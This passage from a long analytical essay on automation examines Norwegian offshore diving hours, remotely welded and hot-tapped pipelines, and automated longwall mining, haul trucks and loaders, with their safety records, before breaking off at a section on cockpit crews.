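| 2023 | 111,388 |
| 2024 | 79,613 |
| 2025 | 53,396 |

From 1985 to 1993 the total stayed between 157,000 and 208,000 hours a year. It almost halved in 1994, and by 1996 it was 83 per cent below the 1993 level. The decline in divers' exposure then stalled, and for three decades the total has swung between about 12,000 and 134,000 hours a year without a visible trend. The average for the past twenty years, about 66,000 hours, is little more than a third of the 1985 to 1993 level but slightly higher than the 1994 to 2003 average of 58,000.

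A single year's total means little in a series this small, because one large project can double it. Scandpower estimated that 60,000 hours kept one diving ship busy for about six months. The starting year also affects the trend. Hours more than doubled between 1982 and 1984, when companies were laying deep gas pipelines, so a series starting at that peak would show a much steeper fall. A series starting in 1975 would show hardly any change, because divers now spend about as many hours under pressure as they did then, when Norway's offshore industry was a few years old.

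Surface-oriented diving, in which the diver goes down from the ship and comes back up the same day, has shrunk almost to nothing. Divers spent 4,774 hours in the water this way in 1987 and 1,236 in 1993. According to Ptil, there was none on the Norwegian shelf in 2021. In 2025 there were 228 hours, according to Havtil's English summary.

### Why the hours fell

Scandpower quotes an earlier report that attributed the fall in saturation diving largely to a decision by most operators, including the state oil company Statoil (now Equinor), to limit diving and to abandon it by 2000. Scientists and journalists were then drawing attention to divers' long-term injuries, and the companies wanted methods that would work in water too deep for people. Scandpower's reference group heard that Statoil and Norsk Hydro were behind the decision and had two other reasons for it. The need to inspect pipelines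 and platforms, one of divers' main jobs around 1990, had fallen sharply, and ROVs had become better and easier to obtain.

The timing of the drop in saturation diving fits a decision by a few large customers better than it fits the progress of ROVs. ROVs already did nine-tenths of the inspection at Ekofisk in 1989, yet that was Norway's busiest year for saturation diving since 1984. The total stayed above 165,000 hours for four more years, then almost halved in one year. Models of bundled adoption and fixed costs also predict sudden exits, but in those models operators leave because they have solved the last task. Operators who had solved it would be unlikely to go back to more than 100,000 hours of diving, as they did in 1997.

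The amount of diving work shrank, and the kind of work also changed. Havtil sorts reported injuries and near misses by the purpose of the dive. Since 2005, the share that happened during construction and repair has risen markedly, while inspection, maintenance and welding inside dry chambers account for a smaller share. Havtil concludes that the focus of diving has moved to construction and repair.

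This evidence is indirect, because Havtil counts accidents by purpose but does not publish hours by purpose. If construction became more dangerous, or if crews reported its accidents more conscientiously, its share of accidents would rise without any change in how divers divided their hours. The numbers are also small (one near miss and two minor injuries in saturation diving in 2025), and Havtil warns that it had to fit older reports into its present categories. The conclusion is still plausible, because Scandpower and the museum's account of Ekofisk both describe inspection being taken over from divers, and neither relies on accident data.

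### What one country's series leaves out

The Norwegian series covers only a small part of a trade that moves between countries. By Scandpower's totals, divers spent about 9.7 million hours in saturation in British waters from 1990 to 2003, against 1.3 million in Norwegian waters. British activity also fell, but more slowly. The same ships and largely the same people worked in both areas, and Norway alone could not keep even one diving ship in continuous work. If a ship takes a British contract for the summer instead of a Norwegian one, the Norwegian total drops even though no machine has replaced anyone.

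Hours in saturation also depend on regulation, since a rule requiring slower decompression would raise them without adding any work on the seabed. The series cannot be used to calculate the divers' share of underwater work, because it has no matching count of ROV hours or installed equipment. That share has almost certainly fallen a long way. The museum writes that most underwater operations now take place without divers, and the seabed holds far more equipment than it did in 1994.

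### Plans and predictions

Certain companies' plan to abandon diving by 2000 is the closest thing in this record to a dated prediction that divers would disappear, though Scandpower reported it second-hand, years later. As the customers, these companies had more control over the outcome than any forecaster, but divers still spent 58,257 hours in saturation in 2000. By 2005, Statoil and Norsk Hydro had a strategy of actively using divers at depths down to 250 metres.

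Scandpower described equipment for repairing pipelines by remote control that was scheduled to end the need for divers below 250 metres by the end of 2004, but this narrower target also slipped. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2010) wrote that remote technology for the larger pipes did not yet exist. Smaller pipes could be joined with mechanical couplings, which were far too expensive at larger sizes. Statoil finished testing a remote welding system for large pipes in October 2014, nearly ten years later than scheduled.

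There is little other evidence of the prediction. In *ROVs evolve into underwater robots* (Francis, 2014), Tom Ayars, a former diver who ran a subsea tooling company, recalled that in his diving days "we were convinced ROVs were going to take our jobs away", but he gave no date. An undated Upstream article says the diving industry "is not about to disappear", without naming anyone who had said it was. Later accounts can also overstate diving's decline. *Diving research to make the impossible possible*, a museum history by Gjerde, says diving on the Norwegian shelf was gradually phased out in the 1990s, but the recorded diving hours contradict this.

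In the 1980s some people in the industry expected divers to go deeper. After a series of test dives, the Norwegian regulator set the limit for acceptable diving at 400 metres. According to Gjerde, nobody ever worked that deep, and the record for the Norwegian shelf is 248 metres.

### One task in detail: tapping a live pipeline

An oil company often wants to join a new pipeline to one that is already carrying gas. Shutting down the old line is slow and expensive, so engineers use a hot tap, which opens a hole in the pipe while the gas keeps flowing. *Deepwater remote welding technology for pipeline repair and hot-tapping*, by Apeland, Berge and colleagues, describes the method. The crew attaches a short branch pipe with a valve to the main pipe and mounts a cutting machine on the valve. The machine cuts through the wall of the main pipe. The crew draws the cutting head back through the valve,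 closes the valve and removes the machine. The new line can then be connected to the branch.

Divers originally did all of this, including the weld that held the branch to the main pipe. They welded in a habitat, a chamber that encloses the pipe and holds gas at the pressure of the surrounding water. Gjerde describes a 60-tonne habitat from the early 1980s that welders could enter from the diving bell in ordinary boiler suits. In August 2000 divers from the ship *Seaway Osprey* tapped Statpipe, a main gas line off Norway, at a depth of about 135 metres. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Hot-tap readies Statpipe for Gullfaks tie-in* (2000), they drilled a hole 30 centimetres wide, and it was the second such operation off Norway.

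Statoil had begun developing a remote method the year before, and machines took over the steps one at a time, starting with the cut. Verley, Armstrong and colleagues (2013) describe in *Subsea Pipelines* how a remotely controlled machine cut the hole in a pipeline called Tampen Link, in 145 metres of water, in 2008. Saturation divers had prepared the site and welded on the tee, the T-shaped fitting that forms the branch. Other firms divided the work the same way. OE Digital's *Remote-controlled hot tapping* describes a drill that an operator runs from a laptop on the ship. Its maker called breakthrough, when the drill pierces the pipe, the most critical part of the process. The step that people most needed to be kept away from was also one of the easier steps to automate, because the machine only has to turn a cutter along a path that the fitting has already fixed.

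In August 2009 Statoil used the method at Ormen Lange, a gas field in the Norwegian Sea, at a depth of 860 metres, where no diver can work. The equipment on the seabed included 100 sensors, 23 cameras and 18 computers, all linked by cable to a control team at the surface (Equinor 2009). The two taps went into tees already on the pipeline, so the hardest step, the weld, was not needed. This redesign was done years in advance and could only help where somebody had correctly guessed that a branch would be needed.

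The last step took until 2012. At Åsgard, also in the Norwegian Sea, Statoil attached a tee to a pipe in 265 metres of water that nobody had prepared for one. Woodward, Fonneland and Bakkevig describe the sequence:

1. Remote tools survey the pipe and strip off its concrete coating and the raised seam where the steel was welded in the factory.
2. A frame lowers the tee onto the live pipe and clamps it tight.
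3. The welding tool lands on the tee, guided by posts. Argon gas drives out the water, and the tool warms the steel.
4. The tool welds the joint from inside the branch, in six passes that take about 1,300 seconds altogether.
5. Remote tools add a valve and the cutting machine, and the crew pressure-tests the whole assembly.
6. The machine cuts the hole and withdraws with the piece of pipe it has cut out. The valve closes behind it.

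A diver's weld made the joint both strong and gas-tight. In the remote version, the clamp supplies the strength, so the robot's weld only has to seal the joint. This simplified the robot's job, but development still took three years of prototypes and trials. After a test in 2011, the engineers changed the heating coils and added a second camera. During welding, an operator and a welding engineer on the ship monitor four measurements, including current and welding speed, which must stay within set limits throughout. People program and supervise the weld, but the tool carries it out, so this step is close to automated, while most of the others are still operated remotely.

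Equinor (2012) reported that the Åsgard job took ten days and that a similar operation with the pipeline shut down might have taken three months. The time saved is a good argument for hot tapping, but it does not show how robots compare with divers, who could also tap a pipe without stopping the gas.

### Choosing the robot in shallow water

The Johan Sverdrup oil field in the North Sea is a better test of that comparison. Statoil (now Equinor) planned to send the field's gas ashore through Statpipe, the pipeline that divers had tapped in 2000. The new connection was at a depth of 110 metres, well within divers' reach, but Equinor's *Hot-tap contract on Johan Sverdrup to IKM Ocean Design* (2015) specified a diverless installation.

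The announcement does not explain why remote equipment was chosen over divers, who could have worked at that depth and kept the gas flowing. The most likely explanation is that the equipment already existed. It belonged to a pool of companies that share its cost, and the welding procedure proved at 265 metres needed only a further validation in early 2016 to cover Johan Sverdrup and another planned tap at 80 metres. Once a company had paid for a method that deep water made necessary, using it in shallow water cost comparatively little and kept divers away from a live gas pipe. The choice also fitted a wider trend. World Oil (2015) reported that companies were replacing divers with ROVs even at shallow depths, for safety and to save money. For cleaning the hulls of floating production vessels, for example, Oceaneering expected an ROV to need half as many people as a diving team of fifteen.

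Joining pipes end to end followed a similar course but took longer. From the 1980s, a welding machine controlled from the ship made these joints in the North Sea, but *Remotely Controlled Hyperbaric Welding of Subsea Pipelines* explains that divers still had to set up the equipment inside the habitat. SINTEF counted about 74 welded connections made with this family of equipment from 1988 to 2010, all at depths that divers could reach. For two decades, the machine did the skilled welding while divers did the fitting and aligning. Both Moravec's paradox and the left-over approach predict this division of work.

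The remaining task existed because of the type of joint. The older method butted two pipe ends together, which required very precise machining and alignment, especially difficult with large pipes. Statoil's engineers replaced it with a sleeve, a slightly wider piece of pipe that slides over the joint and needs much less exact alignment, as plumbers on land had long done. Berge (2015) wrote in *Remote welding habitat provides underwater welding solution* that the main reason for the change was the difficulty of automating the butt joint. The new joint has a built-in crack-like flaw at its root, so the designers made it thicker than strength alone required and allowed for fifty years of crack growth.

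The first system was for pipes of 30 to 42 inches in water between 180 and 1,300 metres deep. DeepOcean used Statoil's remote welding equipment to connect Johan Sverdrup's 36-inch oil pipeline. The Maritime Executive reported in *World's First Diver-Less Remote Hyperbaric Tie-In Completed* (2019) that this was the first diverless connection of its type. When it won the contract, DeepOcean (2017) had called it the first *planned* connection, because until then the equipment had been kept ready for emergencies.

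### The 180-metre limit

Norway's depth limit for diving originated in lifeboat requirements. If a diving ship sinks, divers in saturation must escape in a lifeboat that contains a pressure chamber. A 1985 study for the Norwegian regulator concluded that diving below 180 metres required two such lifeboats, or one with two separate compartments, so that divers living at different pressures could escape at the same time. According to Scandpower, only one ship met that standard, and it was still under construction, so 180 metres became the limit in practice. A second consideration was high pressure nervous syndrome, a disturbance of the nervous system that can begin at about 150 metres.

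Before this, there had been pressure to dive deeper. Norway wanted to bring its gas ashore across the Norwegian Trench, which is about 300 metres deep, and had to show that someone could repair a pipeline there. In February 1978, the American diver David Hoover died during a trial weld at 320 metres in a fjord near Bergen, probably because his supply of breathing gas failed. Statoil and Norsk Hydro withdrew, and the contractors completed the weld in Scotland. Meland's *Diving controversy* gives 1989 as the last year in which anyone dived below 180 metres on the Norwegian shelf. The 1991 rules did not ban deeper dives, but a company had to apply for consent and document that the dives were safe.

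In 2002 Statoil, Norsk Hydro and Esso tried to show that divers could be on call down to 250 metres. Seven divers and a medical student spent twenty days in a chamber on land at the equivalent pressure. Six of the eight later proved to have injuries, and only two of the seven divers could continue their careers. The companies therefore stopped using the procedure, which was the only accepted one for diving below 180 metres, and the regulator made clear that it did not consider deeper diving justifiable.

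Fourteen years later Statoil asked to send divers to 225 metres at three places in the North Sea, including Gullfaks. It argued that divers would be cheaper and more efficient than underwater robots for repairs, pipe-laying and other work, and that better equipment and procedures had made such depths safe again. It also pointed out that divers elsewhere routinely went deeper, and off Brazil they worked at around 300 metres. Researchers at the diving medicine centre in Bergen strongly advised against it because of the risk of lasting harm. After wide press coverage the regulator declined to process the application.

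That same year Statoil was preparing remote hot taps at 80 and 110 metres, where it could have used divers. The two choices are consistent if the cheaper method depends on the task. Statoil owned a share in a proven set of hot-tap tools, and pipes of a given size are much alike. Repairs and modifications vary from site to site, and a diver can adapt to each.

The request also shows that the depth limit caused some of the decline in diving that people credit to machines. Divers can work between 180 and 300 metres, and in other countries they do. Norwegian companies used robots at those depths, even when they thought robots were more expensive, because the regulator would not accept the harm to divers. So a machine may displace people well before it is the cheaper option. The reverse happens in shallow water, where the rules leave the choice to the operator.

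### Why divers stayed

The usual explanation for the diving that remains is old equipment that still needs divers. All fifteen wells that companies had placed on the Norwegian seabed by 1980 needed them. Meland, in *Diverless production wells*, dates the change to 22 December 1986, when Statoil started production from the first wells at Gullfaks A, which engineers had designed to work without divers. Almost every later subsea installation in Norway has been designed the same way, but the old equipment stayed in place. Ayars said in 2014 that much of the hardware in the Gulf of Mexico had no provision for ROVs and would need divers "for some time to come, if not for the life of the hardware". That life can be long, since Statoil expected the Johan Sverdrup field to produce for fifty years.

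The timing supports this, since diverless wells arrived in 1986 and saturation diving hours stayed on their plateau for another seven years. The depths also match, as Scandpower found that the Norwegian fields with diver-dependent equipment lay between about 70 and 160 metres.

If old equipment were the whole explanation, diving should have declined as operators retired it, but the average has not fallen in thirty years. Ageing equipment may need more repair before it is retired, which could hide the decline for a while. Scandpower also expected companies to keep using divers to install new equipment and help lay pipelines, so some of the demand does not come from old equipment. Some old equipment can also be worked on without divers. Statpipe opened in 1985 with no provision for a robot to tap it at Johan Sverdrup, but the tee that Statoil developed can be fitted almost anywhere on such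 a pipe. However, a manifold that earlier owners have altered lacks a pipe's simple, standard shape.

Scandpower gives another reason, which theories of automation mostly overlook. Statoil and Norsk Hydro wanted divers mainly as a reserve in case remote operations failed. Reserve divers need practice and income, but by 2005 companies based in Norway employed only about ten divers, and the country had trained no new bell divers since 1996. The two companies therefore chose to use divers actively, reasoning that a "healthy" diving industry needs a steady amount of work. Some of the recorded diving hours may serve to keep the skill available, like the periods of manual control that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, but for a whole industry. Scandpower did not estimate how many.

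Existing subsea equipment has also held back ROVs. Tyler Schilling, who ran an ROV manufacturer, told Francis that the standard sockets and handles ROVs use to operate this equipment date from a time when the machines could do little, and that the standard had become "a shackle". Schilling also thought that customers asked for too little, because the industry measured productivity only by whether the ROV was running. By then, his own company's ROVs used cameras to keep a tool square to a panel, so the pilot only had to move it up, down, sideways, in or out.

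In 2015 Statoil wanted a "resident" ROV that would stay on the seabed for a year or more, which would save sending a ship each time, and in 2025 Havtil published the study of moving ROV pilots ashore. Both changes would make remote operation cheaper and might in time let ROVs do some of the repairs that divers do now. But ROV pilots already work out of the water, and moving them ashore would not help the ROV grip a joint built for hands.

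Divers spent 326 days in saturation under Norwegian jurisdiction in 2023, 263 in 2024 and 134 in 2025. Havtil expects fairly stable activity in the next few years. It made the same forecast in its report for 2023, before the number of days fell by more than half in two years. The forecast is in effect an assumption that the next few years will probably resemble the last thirty.

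## Mining: evidence from automated machines in operation

Havtil records how long divers spend under pressure but not what they do there. Mining offers better evidence about the work itself, because companies have run automated machines underground and in open pits for years, and researchers have visited the sites to see which tasks people still do.

Engineers have tried longest to remove people from longwall coal mining. Miners first drive two parallel tunnels, or roadways, into a coal seam and join them, which exposes a wall of coal some 200 metres long called the face. A shearer, a machine with rotating cutting drums, travels along the face and slices off coal, which falls onto a conveyor at the foot of the face. A row of hydraulic supports holds up the roof over the machine and the crew. Once the shearer has passed, each support pushes its section of the conveyor up to the fresh coal,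 lowers slightly, pulls itself forward and presses against the roof again. The roof behind the supports collapses. A conveyor that could bend made the process continuous, except where the shearer reverses at each end (Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, 1988).

Work at the face exposes miners to rock falls, dust, noise and methane. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) describes an accident in May 2020 at Grosvenor, an Australian mine. Methane exploded 390 metres underground and seriously burned five miners who were working towards the far end of the face. The study, funded by NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, is the main independent account of mining automation in this section.

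### The remotely operated face

Late in 1961 Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, the state company that ran Britain's mines, decided to equip two coalfaces so that people in a roadway could control every machine on them. The Board called this the Remotely Operated Longwall Face, or ROLF. *Compte rendu de la conférence sur le contrôle à distance de l'équipement* (Chandelle, De Greef and Liegeois, 1965) summarises what the Board's engineers told a conference in Harrogate in November 1964.

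The roof supports were the most automated part. When the shearer had travelled about thirty metres on its return run, an operator pressed a start button, and the supports lowered, advanced and reset themselves in order. Each one triggered the next when its legs reached the right pressure. The system could have moved several groups at once, but for safety the engineers moved one support at a time, as in manual operation.

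Steering the shearer was the main difficulty. A seam rises, dips and changes thickness, and a shearer that strays from it cuts rock or leaves coal behind. The Board's researchers began work on steering in 1957 and built a sensing head that used a radioactive source to measure how much gamma radiation the rock under the seam scattered back. A hydraulic system used the reading to correct the height of the cut.

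The first face, at Newstead colliery, started in January 1963, and the second, at Ormonde, a month later. At Newstead the roof was poor and the electrical equipment was late, so miners at first worked the supports by hand. Bad conditions also bent several of the rams that moved the supports. The plan did not cover the two ends of the face or the roadways, where miners kept digging by conventional methods until the Board brought in machines for some of that work.

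Expectations were still high. Chandelle (1964), in *La télécommande dans deux tailles chassantes en Grande-Bretagne*, wrote that the Board was convinced of the advantages of full automation at the face. In Hansard (1963), the record of British parliamentary debates, a junior minister, John Peyton, called the two faces "a major advance in safety". At Harrogate the Board's deputy director-general for mechanisation said that it hoped to start ten more installations in 1965 and to run a whole colliery by remote control. *New Coal Mine* (1965), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, described a planned "push-button" mine near Nottingham that would need 750 workers, a third of the usual number. But when asked about progress in 1964, Peyton told Parliament that such methods were "not universally applicable" (Hansard, 1964).

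This prediction is much more specific than any in the diving record, since it has a named organisation, a number and a year, but it did not come true. In October 1966 a minister reported that two faces were making "partial use" of the technique (Hansard 1966). By November the Board had withdrawn the first two installations for transfer to other pits, was installing one more and planned a further three (Hansard 1966). The Academy's history, *Technology in Australia 1788-1988* (1988), concludes that ROLF was never widely used and "certainly did not succeed" in mining without people.

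The Academy gives no reason, but contemporary accounts suggest several. Even if the scheme had worked perfectly, it could not have removed every miner from the mine, because it left out the ends and the roadways. Patrick Jenkin, an MP, complained in November 1966 that the Board and the miners' union had not agreed to work such expensive equipment seven days a week. Steering was probably the most serious problem. The Board had used the same sensing head on the Collins Miner, a remotely operated machine for thin seams that its developers also abandoned. *An Assessment of Thin Seam Mining System Technology* (Clark and Caldon, 1980) lists control of the cutting height among that machine's problems.

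Machines that cut and loaded coal produced 37.5 per cent of the Board's deep-mined output in 1960 and more than 70 per cent in early 1964. They needed a driver at the face who could see the coal and steer accordingly.

### The automated longwall today

The Academy's history also claims that by 1987 mining without people was possible along almost the whole face, and that the only remaining barriers were changing direction at the ends and likely industrial disputes. Machines now routinely change direction at the ends, but steering and dealing with trouble along the face are still not routine for them.

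For *Unfolding longwall automation*, Rowland (2025) interviewed engineers at three equipment makers, Eickhoff, FAMUR and HBT, about how a modern face works. The shearer carries an inertial navigation system, which tracks its position from its own movements because satellite signals do not reach underground. The system measures whether the face is straight and how high the drums are cutting. The supports follow the shearer automatically and push the conveyor forward. At the end of the face they move by preset distances so the shearer can cut a wedge into the next slice and turn round. Cameras and sensors send data to a control room, often on the surface, where operators watch and make corrections.

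Inertial navigation gives the position of the shearer but not of the coal. Fiona Mavroudis of Eickhoff told Rowland that seam maps are not accurate enough to use without human correction, and that detecting the boundary between coal and rock remains a "significant unresolved challenge". Engineers are trying to detect it with sound, cameras and laser scanners. Luxbacher (2023) lists a NIOSH contract with a Komatsu subsidiary, from 2021 to 2024, to develop sensors for the boundary. In *A new longwall standard ahead?*, an interview by Rowland and Schmidt, Komatsu's Colten Leviere said that unexpected changes in the seam still need a person.

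The other remaining task is spotting exceptions, such as a blockage or a dangerous patch of roof. According to Mavroudis, people do this, often by walking beside the shearer, which puts them in the area that automation was meant to keep them out of.

All of these engineers work for companies that sell longwall equipment, so their claims about output and safety are less reliable than their statements about what the machines cannot do, although a maker may also describe a gap to promote the product that will fill it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited an automated longwall in Australia and found much the same division of work. Automation had moved two miners to a control room on the surface, but most of the crew were still underground, though in less dangerous places. The surface operators missed the sound and vibration of the machine and could not see where there were no cameras. Haight and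 Burgess-Limerick also report that miners took turns on the surface and underground, which kept up their practical skill, much as Bainbridge's period of manual control was meant to do.

Leviere says many customers run their longwalls in automation more than 85 per cent of the time. At 85 per cent, 72 minutes of an eight-hour shift remain outside automation. Nobody knows in advance when the seam will change or the conveyor will jam, so the crew has to stay within reach for the whole shift instead of travelling in for one scheduled block. The mine therefore has to ventilate the workings and maintain escape routes for them.

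Part of the delay comes from the small market. Karol Bartodziej of FAMUR told Rowland that few companies build electronics for coal mines. Electronics used there must not be able to ignite methane, and he said a manufacturer may stop making a device before it has been adapted and approved. Faster progress in consumer electronics therefore helps miners less than one might expect.

China mines about half the world's coal and has a large state programme to automate its mines, so it could change this picture, but independent evidence is scarce. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a 2023 report of fully automated cutting at one Chinese mine, but they did not visit any mine in China. Even with automated cutting, someone may still be walking beside the shearer at the face.

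### Bolting the roof

A longwall cannot start until miners have driven the roadways around it and secured the roofs. To secure a roof, they drill a hole, typically about two metres deep, push in resin cartridges and a steel bolt with a plate on its end, and spin the bolt to mix the resin. When the resin has set, they tighten the bolt so that the plate clamps the layers of rock together. They repeat this every metre or so. The work is dangerous because the roof is weakest where nobody has bolted it yet.

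On most bolting rigs, the machine powers the drilling, spinning and tightening, while a person chooses the spot, handles the drill rods and loads the resin and bolts. Haight and Burgess-Limerick write that the automated bolting needed to drive roadways without people has been promised but not yet achieved. Luxbacher lists a contract with the Colorado School of Mines, ending in 2024, to improve how machines perceive the roof during automated or remote-controlled bolting. *Envisioning Human–Machine Relationship Towards Mining of the Future* (Kolapo, Ogunsola and colleagues, 2025) describes a roof bolter with a robotic arm that has six directions of movement, but an operator still supervises it through a control screen. In autumn 2025, Mining Magazine reported that Sandvik had launched a more automated machine that both cuts and bolts.

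Bolting is not simple, even though each step is short. The welding robot at Åsgard had guide posts to land on, but a bolting machine has to find its own position on uneven, broken rock. It also has to handle thin rods and cartridges in a cramped tunnel, and repeat the whole process hundreds of times.

Better equipment does not always make miners safer, either. Mark (2024) found that American coal miners' risk of dying in a roof fall stayed almost constant for years up to the 1960s, and that the industry knew its poor safety culture was largely to blame. Remote control can also bring new dangers. *Remote control continuous mining machine crushing accident data study*, by US mine safety officials, examined accidents in which continuous miners, the machines that cut roadways, crushed people who were operating them by remote control. It found that most of these accidents happened while crews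 were moving the machine from one face to another, with the operator still in the same tunnel.

### Haul trucks

Some open-pit mines now run haul trucks without drivers in the cab. A haul truck carries rock from an excavator to a dump or crusher and returns for more, all day, on roads that the mine builds and controls. Developers began work on autonomous versions in the mid-1990s, and the first commercial fleets started in Chile and Australia in 2008. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite figures showing that 1,070 were running worldwide by 2022, 39 per cent more than a year earlier, and that 706 of them were in Australia. The same source forecast more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. Mining Magazine reported in October 2025 that Bagdad, a copper mine in Arizona, had become the first large US mine with a fully autonomous truck fleet.

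Mines made driverless haul trucks possible largely by redesigning the site. Staff draw the roads on a digital map, and each truck follows its assigned lane. Other vehicles in the area carry equipment that broadcasts their position and shows their drivers where the trucks are about to go. Vehicles without this equipment need an escort. A truck brakes if something enters its path. Unlike a driverless taxi, it should meet only people the mine has trained.

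The arrangement fails when the control system's map does not match the pit. In 2014, at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, staff released a new turning loop in the control system, but nobody marked it out in the pit. An autonomous truck turned onto the loop and collided with a water cart whose driver did not know about the loop.

When the drivers left, mines also lost the small observations they made. The trucks cannot detect that a road is wet. A driver would notice the rain, slow down and warn the others by radio. Now someone has to enter a lower speed limit on the map. Loss of grip on wet roads accounted for 27 per cent of autonomous truck incidents at Jimblebar between 2014 and 2018. Water carts, graders and bulldozers still have drivers, and people refuel the trucks, repair them and climb aboard when one gets stuck.

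One controller in Western Australia told a researcher that each controller looked after about 25 trucks, with the help of a "builder" who plans their work. That means two people in an office instead of 25 in cabs. Controllers deal with radio calls, network failures and sliding trucks at once, and an experienced trainer said burnout was common. Several controllers had expected automation to make their work lighter but found that it made it heavier.

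Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2024), in *A Global Perspective on Automation Experience in Mining*, report that nobody in the five countries they studied had involuntarily lost a job to automation in twenty years, and that every company had hired more people. The companies and their staff supplied that information, and growing demand for ore could explain the hiring. The number of drivers could also have fallen sharply without any involuntary job losses. One Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 employees for its new automated operation and chose 80, who then trained in simulators. Maintenance work also grew because sensors, software and networks need specialists.

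### Loaders, drills and 1.4 million cycles

In underground metal mines, the equivalent of the haul truck is the load-haul-dump machine, a low vehicle that scoops up broken ore, carries it along a tunnel and tips it out. More than 50 mines have installed semi-automated versions since 2006. An operator fills the bucket remotely from a control room, and the machine then drives itself to the dump, tips out the ore and returns. At Northparkes, an Australian mine, operators could each run four machines but found it too tiring, so they settled on three.

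People kept doing the scooping because each heap of broken rock is different, although manufacturers now sell systems that fill the bucket automatically. Buckets filled by remote control carry less ore on average than those filled by a driver in the cab.

The largest comparison comes from Kiruna, an iron ore mine in northern Sweden. For a doctoral thesis, Muhammad Tariq analysed about 1.4 million loading cycles by manual and semi-autonomous loaders. *Automation is changing more than just mining machines* (Luleå University of Technology, 2026) summarises the results. Manual loaders carried slightly more per trip, while semi-autonomous loaders were quicker in some parts of the mine. Results differed considerably between areas, and neither type was consistently better.

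With so many cycles, chance is unlikely to explain the differences between areas. But the mine did not assign machines to areas at random, so the effect of automation cannot be separated from those of geology and local practice. The comparison also leaves out hours of use, which may matter more. Miners have to stay away after a blast until the air is safe, but an automated loader can go straight back to work, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick put the gain at four hours. Suppose manual loaders work sixteen hours a day and both types move the same amount of ore per hour. Four extra hours would then raise daily output by 25 per cent, close to the 24 per cent productivity gain that they cite from another study. An automated loader can therefore be worth buying even if it is no faster than a manual one, because it can work when people cannot be there.

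Productivity gains are harder to find across whole companies. Haight and Burgess-Limerick wrote in a 2023 study that mines very commonly reported productivity improvements. A year later they told a NIOSH meeting that companies in Australia, Sweden and Chile were struggling to show such gains after 15 to 20 years, although tyres on automated haul trucks lasted 10,000 hours instead of 4,000. Staff may be reporting improvements in particular machines that the company's spending on networks, training and specialists offsets.

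Drilling is the clearest case of Bainbridge's worry that operators lose skill without practice. At one underground mine, a person had to take over from the automated drills in difficult rock, but the mine reported that its drillers were losing their manual skill. At another metal mine, the drill could bore the whole programmed pattern, but the operator stayed underground beside it in case the ground changed.

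### Incidents and injuries

Safety was the main argument for removing miners, and the evidence for safety gains is stronger than the evidence for productivity gains. At Jimblebar, recorded haul truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the four years when the mine introduced autonomous trucks. Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites, against 2.76 at its manual ones.

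Neither comparison is a controlled experiment. Jimblebar may have improved its safety in other ways at the same time, and most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, where roads and working practices may be better than elsewhere. But site differences could explain Rio Tinto's whole gap only if its autonomous sites had already been ten times safer than the others. If they had been twice as safe, automation would still account for a fivefold reduction.

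Reed, summarising the research for NIOSH in *Automation Safety Research Contracts*, reported that accident data from Australia, Canada and the United States contained no deaths due to automated equipment. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that none of 91,957 American incidents from 2010 to 2020 involved automated mining equipment, but this is weak reassurance because few US mines used such equipment then. Western Australia's data are more informative because its automated fleets are large. The state regulator's database contained 61 incidents with automated machines from 2010 to May 2021, and 53 of them involved haul trucks.

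In the most common type of incident, a human-driven vehicle got into the path of an autonomous truck. This happened 18 times, and seven of these cases ended in a collision. In one near miss, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than ten metres in front of a truck. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that its driver trusted the truck to stop.

Other accidents happened although every part worked as designed. In December 2019, two trucks lost communication and stopped, and two workers went to move them by hand. Nearby light vehicles were also keeping the trucks stopped. When the light vehicles' equipment was switched off, the trucks returned to autonomous mode and moved forward as the workers were climbing aboard or about to. Neither worker was hurt.

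Supervision failed in a similar way at Wilpinjong, an Australian coal mine, in May 2019. A trainee was overseeing three semi-automated bulldozers from a remote station and was looking for a fault on one of them when another reversed into an excavator. The bulldozer kept driving toward its programmed position and pushed into the excavator several times in 14 seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt. The trainee's screen showed the bulldozer only in a small side panel.

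### Which mines automate first

Companies prefer to automate sites where the machines are likely to work and the gain is large. Of the 183 autonomous or semi-autonomous fleets that researchers had counted from public reports by 2022, 44 per cent were in Australia and 16 per cent were in Canada. Many Australian mines are large and remote, and flying workers in and housing them is expensive. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that many mines in the United States were too small or too close to the end of their lives to recover the cost of automation.

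They also saw automation fail at an Alaskan metal mine whose main tunnel is a spiral, with ramps branching off at each level. Drivers forced their loaders round the tight bends, sometimes scraping the walls, but automated loaders stopped when they came too close. The company gave up before it had finished installing them. Northparkes succeeded only at its third attempt. Failures like these are easy to miss, because a list of installations compiled from public announcements will include more successes than abandoned trials, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick deliberately recruited mines that were well advanced in automation.

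Despite this selection, operating data are good evidence that a machine can do a task for years under certain conditions. They are also fairly good evidence that it makes work safer there, since the safety differences are too large for site selection alone to explain. They are poor evidence of how soon the remaining mines will automate. Growth may slow as companies run out of straightforward sites, and the forecast of 1,800 trucks by 2025 implied growth of about 19 per cent a year, half the 2022 rate. Roberts, however, writes in *Productivity and innovation spotlight on automation at IMARC 2025* that the move to autonomous vehicles is speeding up after about 15 years of preparing regulators and the public, but the article promotes an industry conference.

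Companies also automate difficult sites. Some underground mines automated because they were getting deeper and hotter, with more rock bursts and longer journeys to the face.

Companies are also selective about which tasks they automate. Even at pits with driverless trucks, people still operate the excavators that load them, and in 2023 Haight and Burgess-Limerick saw no prospect of automating this work. Companies thought the cost and risk outweighed the benefit, and the safety case was weak because the operator sits in a cab away from most of the danger. An open pit also needs no ventilation, so removing the last excavator operator would save little beyond a wage.

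## Piloting: simulator experiments and accident reports

The mines that kept their excavator operators would have saved little more than a wage by removing each one. Airlines had as little to gain from removing any one member of a cockpit crew, yet they removed three. A long-haul airliner of about 1950 carried two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. By the end of the 1980s, manufacturers were designing even their largest new airliners for two pilots.

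### From five to two

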